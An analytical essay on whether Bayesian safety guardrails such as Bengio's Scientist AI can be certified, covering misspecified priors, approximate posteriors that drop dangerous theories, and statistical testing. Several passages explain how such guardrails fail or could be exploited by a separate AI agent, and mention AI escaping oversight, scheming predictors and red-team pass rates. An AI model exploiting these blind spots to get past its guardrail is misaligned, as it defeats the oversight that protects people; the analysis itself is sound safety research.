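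In the control experiment, the assumption of constant noise was true. In the other, a fair coin decided whether each data point had every variable and the outcome equal to exactly zero or had noise with twice the variance. Only that assumption was wrong. The linear model with the four correct coefficients was still the KL-closest member of the class and still gave the best predictions of Y.

Averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayes did very well in the control experiment but badly in the other, where it favoured models with too many variables and made poor, overconfident predictions. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and it needed much more data with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, but they do not prove this. The problem was smaller but still present when the easy points were close to zero instead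 of exactly zero.

This happens because, under Bayes' rule, an average of many wrong models can get a better logarithmic score than any single model in the class, including the best one. The posterior then need not settle on the best model, and the complicated models keep their weight even though they predict Y badly. Cross-validation by logarithmic score, which an auditor might naturally use as a check, failed too.

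Their proposed repair raises the likelihood to a power η between zero and one before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. For the robot, η = 0.5 would halve the evidence in each run. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the data in order, forms the posterior from the earlier points, and measures how badly a theory drawn from that posterior predicts the next point. It keeps the η with the smallest total loss. Because it scores theories individually rather than scoring their average prediction, it penalises a posterior whose theories disagree.

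In the misspecified experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as the control to reach a given accuracy, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. In the control, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes. Choosing η by a Bayesian method did not work.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their test data as "evilly chosen" and say that whether similar failures occur with real data needs further study. Their result matters for safety because a small and plausible error about noise caused the failure, and the extra points that triggered it looked like successes. Tempering the likelihood would not fix the constant-rate guardrail. With η = 0.4 and a million observations, its interval would be about 1.6 times as wide but still centred on 0.005. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan's work on what they call Bayesian brittleness shows that, for some quantities, an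 arbitrarily small change to the model can move the posterior estimate almost anywhere in its possible range.

### The dispute over Bayesian arrogance

Philosophers disagree about whether convergence theorems count in favour of Bayesian reasoning. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), Belot (2013) argues that they are a liability, because they require a Bayesian to be certain in advance that she will converge to the truth, even on problems where no method seems likely to succeed.

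In one of Belot's examples, a Bayesian sees an endless sequence of binary digits, one at a time, and must judge whether it encodes a rational number. An adversary can choose the digits so that any Bayesian fails to converge to the truth. He shows zeros until her probability for "rational" passes 0.9, then digits of an irrational number until it drops below 0.1, and so on. If her probability keeps crossing these thresholds, it never settles. If it fails to cross one, he stays at that stage forever and she never reaches the right answer. There are infinitely many such sequences, and she must give the whole collection probability zero. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), Belot makes a similar criticism about forecasting. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain that her forecasts will match the observed frequencies, but for each forecaster the sequences on which this happens are topologically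 rare.

Simon Huttegger replies in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that most of the worry disappears if we treat learning as based on an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. The Bayesian then expects, with high probability, to be close to the truth by some sample size, and she need not be certain of anything at any particular point. This is a more modest expectation, but that probability is still her own degree of belief.

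Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, criticize the topological standard instead. In a topologically typical sequence of coin tosses, the frequency of heads swings forever between nearly zero and nearly one. Someone whose beliefs matched this notion of "typical" would have to be nearly certain, before the first toss, that the frequency would never settle, which is not modest. They propose consensus as a better test of modesty, under which people who disagree should come to agree as they see more of the same evidence.

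Nielsen and Stewart think this reply misreads Belot, who they say never endorsed such strong conditions. They answer him by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability of their union. Without it, a Bayesian may doubt that her own beliefs will converge to the truth. Gong and colleagues object that a posterior can then converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, which is worse than doubt. *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* takes Belot's argument as a reason to replace a single prior with a set of priors.

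None of these replies helps a developer who cites convergence in a certificate. By Doob's theorem, the engineer with the hand-made prior over collision counts is also certain at the outset that she will find the truth. Every prior, good or bad, gives this certainty, so it is not evidence that a particular prior is good. The consensus test is more useful, since an auditor could start from a different prior and see whether the two opinions merge. But if both priors leave out the same hazard, the auditor and the developer will agree on a wrong answer.

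### A prior over everything that can be written down

The Scientist AI programme has a serious answer to all this, which is to use a class large enough to include any theory a person could state. Bengio's length-based prior measures each theory's length "in some language", and he adds that theories humans have already proposed would start with an advantage. An existing theory needs only a reference, such as a citation to a paper, while a new one has to be written out in full. If the library held 100 million works, a reference would take about 27 bits, so even a long technical theory could have a prior weight of about one in a hundred million.

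This defence deals well with the constant-rate example. The theory that harm depends on context is easy to state, and it gains about 0.025 nats per observation over the best constant rate, so the data would outweigh even a 900-bit prior penalty after about 25,000 observations. The class also satisfies Schwartz's condition for many truths that no program expresses exactly. A hand-picked family of models offers no comparable protection.

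The choice of language is harder to defend. A theory's length in one programming language exceeds its length in another by at most the size of a program that translates between them, a fixed constant that doesn't affect the limit theorems. Suppose the translator takes 100 kilobytes. Changing the language could then change the relative weight of two theories by a factor of up to 2^800,000, or about 555,000 nats. If the true theory started that far behind, the engineers would need about 1.8 million runs to close the gap at the robot's 0.31 nats per run, instead of the twenty that gave odds of about 500 to 1 from an even start. For the hazard that appears once in a million observations, they would need about 340 billion. The gap could be much smaller in practice, but nobody has shown that it is. Someone could also design a language in which one character means "the shortcut is safe". Bengio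 and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that somebody might engineer the prior or the data collection to steer the posterior towards harmful outcomes, and their safety argument requires a neutral process for choosing both.

References to human theories help less than they seem to, because each theory usually covers a small part of the world. A world model that combined a thousand of them would need 27,000 bits for the references alone. If even the best hypothesis a human could conceive is false, the class may be misspecified, and the posterior can concentrate on a theory that fails in a rare context.

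Any prior whose predictions a program can calculate also gives zero weight to at least one computable theory. For a sequence of yes-or-no observations, a slightly longer program could calculate the prior's prediction at every step and output whichever answer had the lower predicted probability. The first n outputs then have a predicted probability of at most 2^−n. If the prior gave this second program weight w, that probability could never fall below w, so w must be zero. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in the 1960s against Rudolf Carnap's theory of induction.

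The prior over all programs can give weight to every computable theory only because the prior itself cannot be computed. Some programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general method can identify them all. The claim to cover every theory therefore holds only for the ideal posterior, not for anything a developer deploys. A predictor that can be computed leaves out at least one theory, in which the world runs a copy of the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts. That theory is contrived, but less so when the predictor is a guardrail and the world includes an AI agent that can query it.

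### A neural network as the prior

If a developer trains an ordinary neural network and treats it as Bayesian, the prior is whatever distribution over functions the network's design and random starting weights imply. In the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic argued that the Bayesian part of Bengio's programme adds little in this case. A defender replied that Bayesian methods consider several hypotheses, so they should handle unfamiliar situations better than a single trained network, or at least show when a situation is too unfamiliar for reliable predictions.

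The critic asked why that should follow. Suppose the ceiling light in all the robot's logs was broken only when the load was heavy, and networks learn "broken light means danger" more easily than the real cause, the load. Most networks in the posterior will then have learned the wrong rule, and so will most members of an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different starting points. Both the posterior and the ensemble will make confident, wrong predictions about a heavy load under a working light. The critic also asked why, if some other prior would do better, we shouldn't train an ordinary network to match it.

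The defender conceded that with a neural-network prior, a Bayesian learner should in the limit behave much like a very large ensemble, but he still saw possible advantages in the Bayesian version. An ensemble might have to be enormous to approximate it accurately. Theorems might be easier to prove for the Bayesian version, and its prior might be easier to interpret or change. It might also be easier to condition on very unlikely events, such as the execution of a particular complex plan. Of these advantages, the critic thought only interpretability was important, and he did not think it required a Bayesian approach.

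The critic seems right about average predictions in unfamiliar situations, because there only the prior distinguishes between the theories that fit the data. For a cautious guardrail, however, unlikely theories matter most, and a small ensemble will usually miss them. If a theory has 1% posterior weight, a hundred networks sampled from the posterior have a 37% chance of including no example of it, and four networks have a 96% chance. Ensembles of about four are common, and a commenter on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, another forum thread, recalled that in practice they seemed to outperform at least one method that was more explicitly Bayesian. That is evidence about their ordinary accuracy, but little evidence about whether they include dangerous theories with small weights.

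Evidence from real networks gives little reason to treat their weights as a well-behaved prior over theories. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a Bayesian final layer to predict properties of molecules. As they increased the training set from 1% to 20% of the available data, the average posterior spread of that layer's weights grew from 0.05 to 0.11, even though prediction errors and predictive uncertainty fell. They used approximate inference, so the exact posterior may have behaved differently. They also cite benchmarks in which Bayesian networks were often overconfident where data were sparse, which is where accurate uncertainty matters most for a guardrail.

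### Testing a claim about prior weight

A developer can check a prior before trusting it. Diaconis and Freedman recommend the "what if" method, which is to invent a dataset, calculate the posterior, and ask whether it is a sensible response. They also show that the most informative datasets are those that the best-fitting theory makes far more likely than the prior-weighted average does, because the posterior is then most sensitive to small changes in the prior. For the engineer who gave the high-risk theory a weight of 10^−139, the best-fitting theory makes 400 collisions in 1,000 runs about 10^135 times as likely as the prior-weighted average does, which should make her reconsider her prior. The method checks a prior only against possibilities that somebody thinks of.

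A developer could also state a minimum weight for the truth and let an auditor try to refute it. Let m(D) be the prior-weighted average probability of the data D. If the true theory has a prior weight of at least w, m(D) is at least w times the probability that the true theory gives the data. Now let an auditor choose any rival method of forecasting in advance, and let R(D) be the probability that it gives the same data. By Ville's inequality, the rival's advantage over the true theory reaches a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, at every sample size,

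R(D) / m(D) < 1 / (w · δ).

If the ratio ever reaches this limit, the auditor can reject the claimed weight, with at most a δ probability of wrongly rejecting it. The rival need not be true or belong to the class.

Suppose the developer of the constant-rate model claims that the truth has a weight of at least 2^−1000, and the auditor sets δ at 0.01. The limit is then about 698 nats. A rival that distinguishes the dangerous context would pass this limit after about 28,000 observations. For the hazard that appears once in a million observations, a rival with the correct rates would need about 430 million observations to pass it. If the developer claims only that the weight is positive, no finite dataset can refute the claim.

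Passing the test is weak evidence, since it may mean only that the auditor had no better idea than the developer. The test also cannot detect errors in contexts that never occur in the data, so engineers would have to create those contexts, for example by staging the broken light and the heavy load in an empty bay with dummies instead of people. If the constant rate of 0.005 were right, the probability of five or more harms in ten staged runs would be below one in a billion.

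## Does the trained network match the exact posterior?

Even if a prior passes all these tests, a developer may learn little about her system. The convergence theorem and the credible-set bound apply to P_n, but users get their answers from Q. If training leaves Q with almost no weight on a theory that holds a large share of P_n, neither result covers those answers.

### Why approximation is hard

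In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on others, and the causal models in the Scientist AI proposal have a similar structure. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

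Cooper encoded a puzzle as a network of random variables. Suppose the puzzle has 1,000 switches and a long list of conditions on their settings. A fair coin sets each switch, and one more variable records whether all the conditions hold. The probability that they all hold is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for computing exact probabilities could determine whether any such puzzle can be solved.

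A rough answer to the same question is easy to get by tossing the coins 10,000 times and counting the successes, which gives a standard error of at most 0.005. This method fails when the question is conditional on evidence that the simulations almost never reproduce. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating a conditional probability is also NP-hard, for any fixed error tolerance below 0.5.

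To see why, suppose a fast method could estimate the probability that switch 1 is on, given that all the conditions hold, with an error below 0.5. If the switch is on in every solution, the true probability is 1, so the estimate is above 0.5. If it is off in every solution, the estimate is below 0.5. Turning the switch on when the estimate exceeds 0.5, and off otherwise, therefore always leaves at least one solution. Repeating this for the other 999 switches would solve the puzzle.

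No known fast method can guarantee an error of at most 0.49 for every Bayesian network, and a harm estimate with that much error would be close to useless. Conditioning a world model on its training data is the difficult case, because any particular large dataset has a tiny probability in advance. These are worst-case results, however, and some posteriors are much easier to approximate. Bengio hopes that a neural network can exploit regularities that many theories share. That may work, but showing that it has worked requires evidence about the particular neural network and posterior.

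### A theory that disappears

Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers want to send it through a new hall with glass doors, but it has only driven in aisles without glass. Under the working-sensor theory, its sensors can detect glass and the chance of harm in the hall is 0.01. Under the blind-spot theory, they can't and the chance is 0.9. Both theories fit the past runs equally well, and the exact posterior gives the working-sensor theory a probability of 0.6 and the blind-spot theory 0.4. The posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.366, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 blocks the route.

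Now suppose the approximation keeps only the working-sensor theory. It puts the risk at 0.01, and the guardrail lets the robot through. If the engineers sampled a thousand theories from the network to check this estimate, all thousand would be the working-sensor theory and would give the same 0.01, so the estimate would look very precise. Even if the network gave the blind-spot theory a weight of one in a million instead of zero, a thousand samples would have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. Testing the network on held-out past runs would not help either, because none of them involved glass.

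Bengio calls this error a missing mode and considers it the most dangerous. The table compares its effect on the robot's guardrail with those of his other two kinds of error, slightly inaccurate probabilities and spurious modes (false theories). The last column uses the 2024 rule, which judges an action by the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability.

| Weights in the network | Average risk | Decision on the average | Risk under the 2024 rule |
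|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: 60% working-sensor, 40% blind-spot | 0.366 | Block | 0.9 |
| Slightly inaccurate: 65% and 35% | 0.32 | Block | 0.9 |
| Blind-spot theory missing | 0.01 | Allow | 0.01 |
| Half the weight on a false theory with a risk of 0.9 | 0.63 | Block | 0.9 |
| Half the weight on a false theory with no risk | 0.18 | Allow | 0.9 |

Bengio's ranking suits a guardrail that rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm, because a false theory can only make it more cautious. He also notes that spurious modes are easier to catch, because the network generates them and the developer can check each one against the data. But the last row shows that a guardrail that averages, as the 2026 design does, can also fail because of a false theory that predicts no harm, so its developers should worry about both kinds of mode.

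Bengio adds that one network would both propose the AI's actions and screen them, so any theory missing from the screening would also be missing from the planning. An AI that lacked the blind-spot theory could not plan to exploit the glass doors, though the robot could still drive into one by accident. This protection does not apply when the guardrail screens the proposals of a separate AI agent, which might have the theory that the guardrail lacks.

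### Sampling and fitting

Different methods of approximation can lose the blind-spot theory in different ways.

Markov chain Monte Carlo moves from one theory to a neighbouring one at random and accepts each move with a probability chosen so that, in an endless run, the time spent at each theory matches its posterior probability. It doesn't minimise anything, and it needs only the ratio of two theories' posteriors, which is much easier to calculate than either one. But a finite run may miss a theory that has substantial posterior probability. Suppose the only path from the working-sensor theory to the blind-spot theory passes through a half-edited program that fits the data badly and has a posterior probability of one in a billion. Starting from the working-sensor theory, a sampler that proposes each neighbour half the time would need about 2.4 billion steps on average to reach the blind-spot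 theory, and would have about one chance in 2,400 of reaching it within a million steps.

The usual check is to compare several runs from different starting points. If all of them start near the theory that the sensor works, their results will agree but share the same omission.

Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions, often with a single peak, for the member closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the KL divergence of the approximation from the posterior. Because this divergence is an average under the approximation, it heavily penalises giving weight to bad theories and only lightly penalises leaving out good ones. An approximation that keeps only the working-sensor theory has a divergence of ln(1/0.6), about 0.51 nats, and one that keeps only the blind-spot theory has a divergence of 0.92. A broad peak that covers both would also cover the poor theories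 between them. If it put half its weight on theories with a combined posterior of one in a billion, its divergence would be about 9.7 nats. The best single-peaked approximation therefore leaves out the blind-spot theory.

The developer can't see the 0.51 nats because fitting software reports log m(D) minus the divergence, where m(D) is the prior-weighted average probability of the data. A reported value of −5,000.51 could mean that log m(D) is −5,000 and the fit has dropped a theory, or that log m(D) is −5,000.51 and the fit is perfect. Calculating m(D) would distinguish the two cases, but the method was meant to avoid that difficult calculation.

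### Training a network to give posterior answers

Amortized inference trains a network to estimate the posterior directly from a dataset. In its standard form, the developer draws a theory from the prior, simulates a dataset from that theory, and trains the network to assign high probability to the theory given the dataset. After many repetitions, the network can estimate the posterior for a new dataset almost instantly. Older methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo are slower to reuse because they have to run the entire chain again for each new observation, as Zhai, Jeong and Ročková (2025) point out in *Conditional Flow Matching for Bayesian Posterior Inference*.

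*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as minimising, up to a constant, the KL divergence between the true posterior and the network's answer, averaged over the datasets that the prior and simulator generate. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in variational inference, so it penalises the network for leaving out theories that the true posterior supports. If the network gives the blind-spot theory a weight of one in a million, its divergence on that dataset is about 4.9 nats.

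This penalty can have little effect on the average loss. If datasets on which the network makes this mistake turn up once in a million simulations, the mistake adds only about five millionths of a nat to the average. In that case, a developer who trains on 50,000 simulated datasets has a 95% chance of never generating one. Real data may also differ from anything the simulator produces, and Khoo and colleagues note that the network's answers then get worse.

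Scientist AI applies amortization differently, training the network to answer many queries about one fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require the training loss to average over queries and to give safety-relevant ones at least a minimum total weight. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum weight for any particular question. If a million safety queries shared a tenth of the weight equally, the question about glass doors would get one ten-millionth of the total.

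When the 2026 system averages over explanations at run time, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on a query, such as "the sensors can't detect glass", and the predictor assigns them probabilities. The blind-spot theory can then affect an answer that the network would get wrong if it answered in one step. This will not help if the Explainer never proposes the statement or the predictor gives it almost no probability.

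### A theorem that assumes the gap will close

Consistency theorems for amortized inference usually assume that such errors vanish. A recent example from medical statistics is Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *AIM*, who train a network to estimate how quickly patients move between stages of a disease when doctors see them only at scheduled visits. The trained network analyses a new dataset in milliseconds, and in their simulations the median speed-up over fitting the model afresh ranged from 154-fold to 2,308-fold.

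The consistency proof has three steps. The first is to show that the exact posterior given a summary of the data concentrates on the true parameters as the number of patients grows. Among other conditions, the prior must be positive near the true parameters, and different parameters must produce different summaries.

Next they show that as the number of simulated training datasets grows, the network approaches this posterior in KL divergence, averaged over simulated datasets. The theorem assumes that the networks under consideration can come arbitrarily close to the posterior and that training finds the network with the lowest loss.

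To combine these results, they assume that the divergence also goes to zero on the sequence of datasets actually observed. This does not follow from convergence of the average over simulations, because the average can go to zero while the divergence on one particular dataset remains large. The rest then follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the error in any probability to the square root of half the divergence.

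Pinsker's inequality holds for any finite divergence, so it could support a certificate. If the divergence were at most 0.005 nats, none of the network's probabilities would be wrong by more than 0.05. But Zhu and Zhang's theorem gives no figure for the divergence at any number of simulations.

Their tests show the gap matters at realistic sizes. In each of three scenarios, they simulated 100 test datasets with 5,000 patients and counted how often the network's 95% intervals contained the true parameters. In the simplest model, coverage was 93% to 98%. When they added patient characteristics, it fell to 85% for one parameter, and in the largest model it ranged from 87% to 99%. Fitting the same models directly gave coverage of 90% to 98%.

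Chance alone would rarely move a true 95% rate by more than four or five points in 100 datasets, so 85% reflects a real error. The interval's centre was off, with an average estimate of 0.472 for a true value of 0.5. Its width was not the problem, since its standard deviation was about 1.5 times that of direct fitting. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge some loss of calibration compared with direct fitting, and found that coverage changed little with more than 50,000 training simulations. One possible reason is that their network describes every posterior as a mixture of twelve simple bell curves, which may not come as close to the true posterior as the theorem assumes.

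Zhai and colleagues prove a related result for a network that gradually transforms random noise into samples from the posterior. They show that the learned posterior converges to the exact one in 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. This result is also asymptotic, and the distance can be small even when the network omits a theory. If a theory with a posterior weight of one in 10,000 lies one unit away from the rest, dropping it changes the distance by only about 0.01. A guardrail that uses the worst credible theory would need to include it. The 2026 Scientist AI paper likewise assumes that the predictor converges to P_n on deployment queries.

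### Experiments on neural-network posteriors

Two older studies treated a network's weights as the unknown theory and sampled them according to Bayes' rule. Both used networks that were small by current standards, so the studies are mainly of historical interest.

In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that predictions averaged over the sampled posterior were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. They got better results by sharpening the posterior, which is now called using a cold posterior. Sharpening should not have helped if the prior and likelihood had been right and the sampling accurate.

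In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues ran a much more exact sampler on hundreds of specialised processors. Its predictions were better than those of ordinary training, without sharpening the posterior. They attributed the cold-posterior effect mostly to a choice in the experimental setup, training on altered copies of the same images. An ensemble's predictions were closer to the sampler's than standard variational inference's predictions were.

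The same study found that the accurately sampled posterior did badly on test images that differed from the training images, for example because of added noise, and could do worse than ordinary training. The extra computation had brought the network closer to P_n, but P_n itself predicted poorly on these inputs.

More recent work suggests that a Bayesian network's reported uncertainty can come from a source other than the posterior. Choi and colleagues explain how their networks could grow more certain with more data even as the posterior over the last layer's weights widened. They start by approximating the variance of a prediction as the sum of z² × σ² over the network's internal features, where z is the strength of a feature for a given input and σ is the spread of the weight attached to it.

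A network's predictions can become less uncertain even as the average spread of its weights grows. Suppose a network has two features, each with a strength of 1 and a weight spread of 0.05. The standard deviation of its prediction is about 0.071. After more training, the spreads might be 0.02 and 0.20, which raises the average to 0.11. If the strengths are now 1.4 and 0.05, the network relies almost entirely on the feature with the small spread, and the standard deviation of its prediction falls to about 0.030. Choi and colleagues found this pattern on six datasets of molecular properties. When they added penalties that disrupted it, predictive uncertainty rose.

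They also changed the training objective to encourage the pattern. This reduced the average uncertainty without hurting accuracy, and made the uncertainty track the amount of data in each region more closely. That may be a real improvement, but it also means a developer can lower a network's reported uncertainty without collecting new data, so a certificate should not rely on a narrow interval as evidence that the data settled the question. The study is limited because only the last layer was Bayesian, and the method assumed that layer's weights were independent.

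None of these experiments used a posterior over theories written in language, as Scientist AI would. They give more direct evidence about how reliable the approximation methods are than about how hard Scientist AI's posterior would be to approximate.

### What a developer can check

Simulation-based calibration, which Sean Talts and colleagues described in 2018, tests an approximate posterior on simulated data whose true parameters are known. The analyst draws a parameter from the prior and simulates a dataset from it. She then draws, say, 99 samples from the approximate posterior and records the true value's rank among them. If the approximation is exact, all 100 possible ranks should appear about equally often over many repetitions. Too many ranks at both ends mean that the approximation is overconfident, and a lopsided pattern means that it is biased.

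The test can find a missing mode. Among simulated datasets that resemble the robot's past runs, about 40% would come from the blind-spot theory, and the network would get those badly wrong. The chance that ten of these simulated datasets include no such case is only 0.6%. But datasets like the real one can be hard to simulate. A random draw from a prior over all programs will almost never produce anything like the record of human science. Scientist AI's network also learns from one fixed dataset, so each new simulated dataset would need a new training run.

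An approximation that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes the calibration test perfectly, because the true value and the samples then come from the same distribution. Good calibration on average therefore does not show that a network has learned anything from the data.

An analyst can use importance weights to test the approximation on the real dataset. The analyst samples theories from the network and weights each one by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability the network gave it. If the approximation is exact, every theory has the same weight. Large differences show that the network gives some theories too little probability. In 2018 Yuling Yao and colleagues proposed a widely used version that measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is.

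The check covers only theories that appear in the sample. If the network keeps only the working-sensor theory, all the weights are equal and the approximation gets a perfect score. If the network instead gives the blind-spot theory a probability of one in a million, nearly every sample of a thousand draws would still look perfect. In the rare sample that contained the theory, its weight would be more than 600,000 times that of any other, and the effective sample size would fall to about one. A good score on importance weights is therefore weak evidence that no theory is missing.

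An engineer who already suspects that the sensors have a blind spot can run a better check. She can write down the blind-spot theory and compare its prior times likelihood with that of a theory the network favours. The ratio is 0.4 to 0.6, and she can calculate it without knowing m(D). If the network gives the blind-spot theory almost no weight, she has proved that the network is missing it. The same principle underlies Bengio's proposals to search with a more exploratory model and to include theories from the scientific record. The 2026 design automates part of this, but only for hazards that someone has written about. When the dataset records someone's claim, the Explainer must consider whether the claim is true. If a technician once wrote that the sensors can't see glass, the Explainer will consider that possibility whenever a query involves that record.

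Khoo and colleagues add a check for unfamiliar data. They compare the real observations with those the simulator would typically produce for the same summary, and adjust the summary if the two differ too much. This helps with outliers, the problem they study, but it will not detect the blind-spot theory, because the robot's past runs are ordinary under both theories.

### Errors that would have to be coordinated

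Some gap between Q and P_n will always remain, so Bengio and colleagues (2026) also offer a safety argument that does not require the gap to be small. They argue that a network with scattered errors is much less dangerous than one whose errors combine to allow a particular harm. The argument covers harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, but not harms from uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or compute.

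The designer names a harmful event H and sets a limit, A_safe, on how much the system may add to the log-odds of H. For any predictor, P_n gives two probabilities of H, one assuming that people deploy the predictor behind its own guardrail and the other assuming that the system declines every query. The predictor counts as dangerous if deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. For example, if H has a 1% chance when the system declines every query, a limit of 0.7 allows that chance to rise to about 2%.

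Training involves chance, because the network starts from random weights and sees the data in random order. At each step t there is therefore some probability that the training process has produced a dangerous predictor. Theorem 5.26 bounds it:

Pr(the predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define these factors by sorting predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that predictors in the same band are about equally far from P_n on average. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

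The proof bounds the dangerous fraction within each band at step t by C_bad times its initial value, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so it obeys the same bound. The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists and that training never reaches a set of predictors that random initialization could not.

Unlike the accuracy argument, the result holds at every training step, even before the network has converged. But it covers each step separately. If a developer saves 1,000 versions during training and chooses one after looking at all of them, the bound on her choice could be up to 1,000 times larger, unless she can show that her method of choosing does not favour dangerous versions.

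Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Any concentration on the dangerous predictors would therefore have to come from an accidental correlation with something that the optimiser does respond to. They expect R_shell to be small because a difficult harm requires many errors in the right places. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

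A missing mode shows how much depends on that assumption. A network that lacks one theory about how vulnerable people respond to flattery could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one in 100 networks at a given loss lacked the theory, the dangerous fraction of networks at that loss could be as high as 0.01, even if none of them aimed at the harm. Defenders of the argument can reply that most omissions have nothing to do with H, that some would make the guardrail more cautious, and that leaving out an important theory should raise the loss on safety queries. These replies make the dangerous fraction smaller, but nowhere near as small as 10^−20,000.

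Appendix B of the paper sets out the geometry behind the hope that R_shell is small. It bounds the dangerous fraction of a band B at step t by

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B].

The first three terms count against safety. K_B(t) measures how well dangerous predictors can be identified from the features that training responds to, K_B^μ measures how much random initialization favours those predictors, and N_H(B) is the number of error patterns that would allow H. In the last term, d_B is roughly the number of queries on which predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ_B measures how unusual a dangerous pattern is per query.

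In the simplest case, a predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are a million queries, the harm depends on 100 of them, and a predictor is dangerous if those 100 account for at least 1% of its squared error. Their typical share would be 0.01%, and the last term would be about 18,000. The other terms would have to be enormous to matter. If errors instead tend to fall on those 100 queries, so that 1% is their typical share, the last term offers no protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes. A theory that matters only in rare situations creates such directions.

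The theorem therefore gives better reason to rule out a network that schemes than one with a blind spot. It also defines danger relative to the posterior P_n, so if P_n gives the blind-spot theory too little weight, a predictor that copies this mistake will not count as dangerous.

Neither factor can be computed directly, so Bengio and colleagues suggest only indirect tests. A developer can look for dangerous predictors in a narrow loss band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Randomly initialised networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's, so simple sampling would not reach the bands that matter most, and the paper suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics. For K_B(t), it suggests testing whether training signals, such as gradient size, can predict which networks in a band belong to a stand-in for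 the dangerous set.

A developer could try to estimate the left-hand side of the bound directly. If she trained 300 networks independently and found none of them dangerous, she could claim with 95% confidence that her training process produces a dangerous one less than 1% of the time. This finite-sample guarantee wouldn't need C_bad or R_shell, but it would require 300 training runs, and she would have to judge each network against P_n, which she can't compute.

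## What can be guaranteed without trusting the prior?

A developer can't compute P_n, but she can record the outcome after each of the network's predictions. Four statistical tools turn such records into guarantees. They require no knowledge of how the trained predictor Q works internally, and their guarantees hold at a finite sample size even if the prior gives the true theory no weight. But most of them bound only an average over cases like those in the record.

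### Held-out testing

Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers set aside n independent cases and never train on them. They run the finished guardrail on these cases and count a failure whenever it allows an action that ends in a collision. If the true failure rate is p, the guardrail gets through all n cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound after a clean record is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

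p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the 3/n bound is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. A failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in n trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no disaster can rule out rates above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%. The method also works when failures occur. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

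As with the self-driving car, certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure. The robot would need 5.7 years to complete them at one supervised run a minute, day and night. Targets for life-critical systems have traditionally ranged from one failure in ten million missions to one in a billion, and the stricter target would take three billion missions without a failure. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that neither testing nor the other available methods can usually demonstrate such reliability for complex software.

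Even a record that long can miss failures in rare contexts. Suppose a context makes up one case in a million, and the guardrail wrongly allows an action there that causes harm half the time. Three million cases would include about three visits to that context, and the chance of seeing no harm is about 22%. The certified claim of at most one failure in a million would be true, because the overall rate is one in two million, but the action would still cause harm half the time in that context.

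*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output. If a model passes all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used test set, its harm rate is at most 0.57% with 95% confidence. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and passing all of them lowers the limit to 0.14%. These limits are useful for common harms, but a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% still has a 59% chance of passing all 520 AdvBench prompts.

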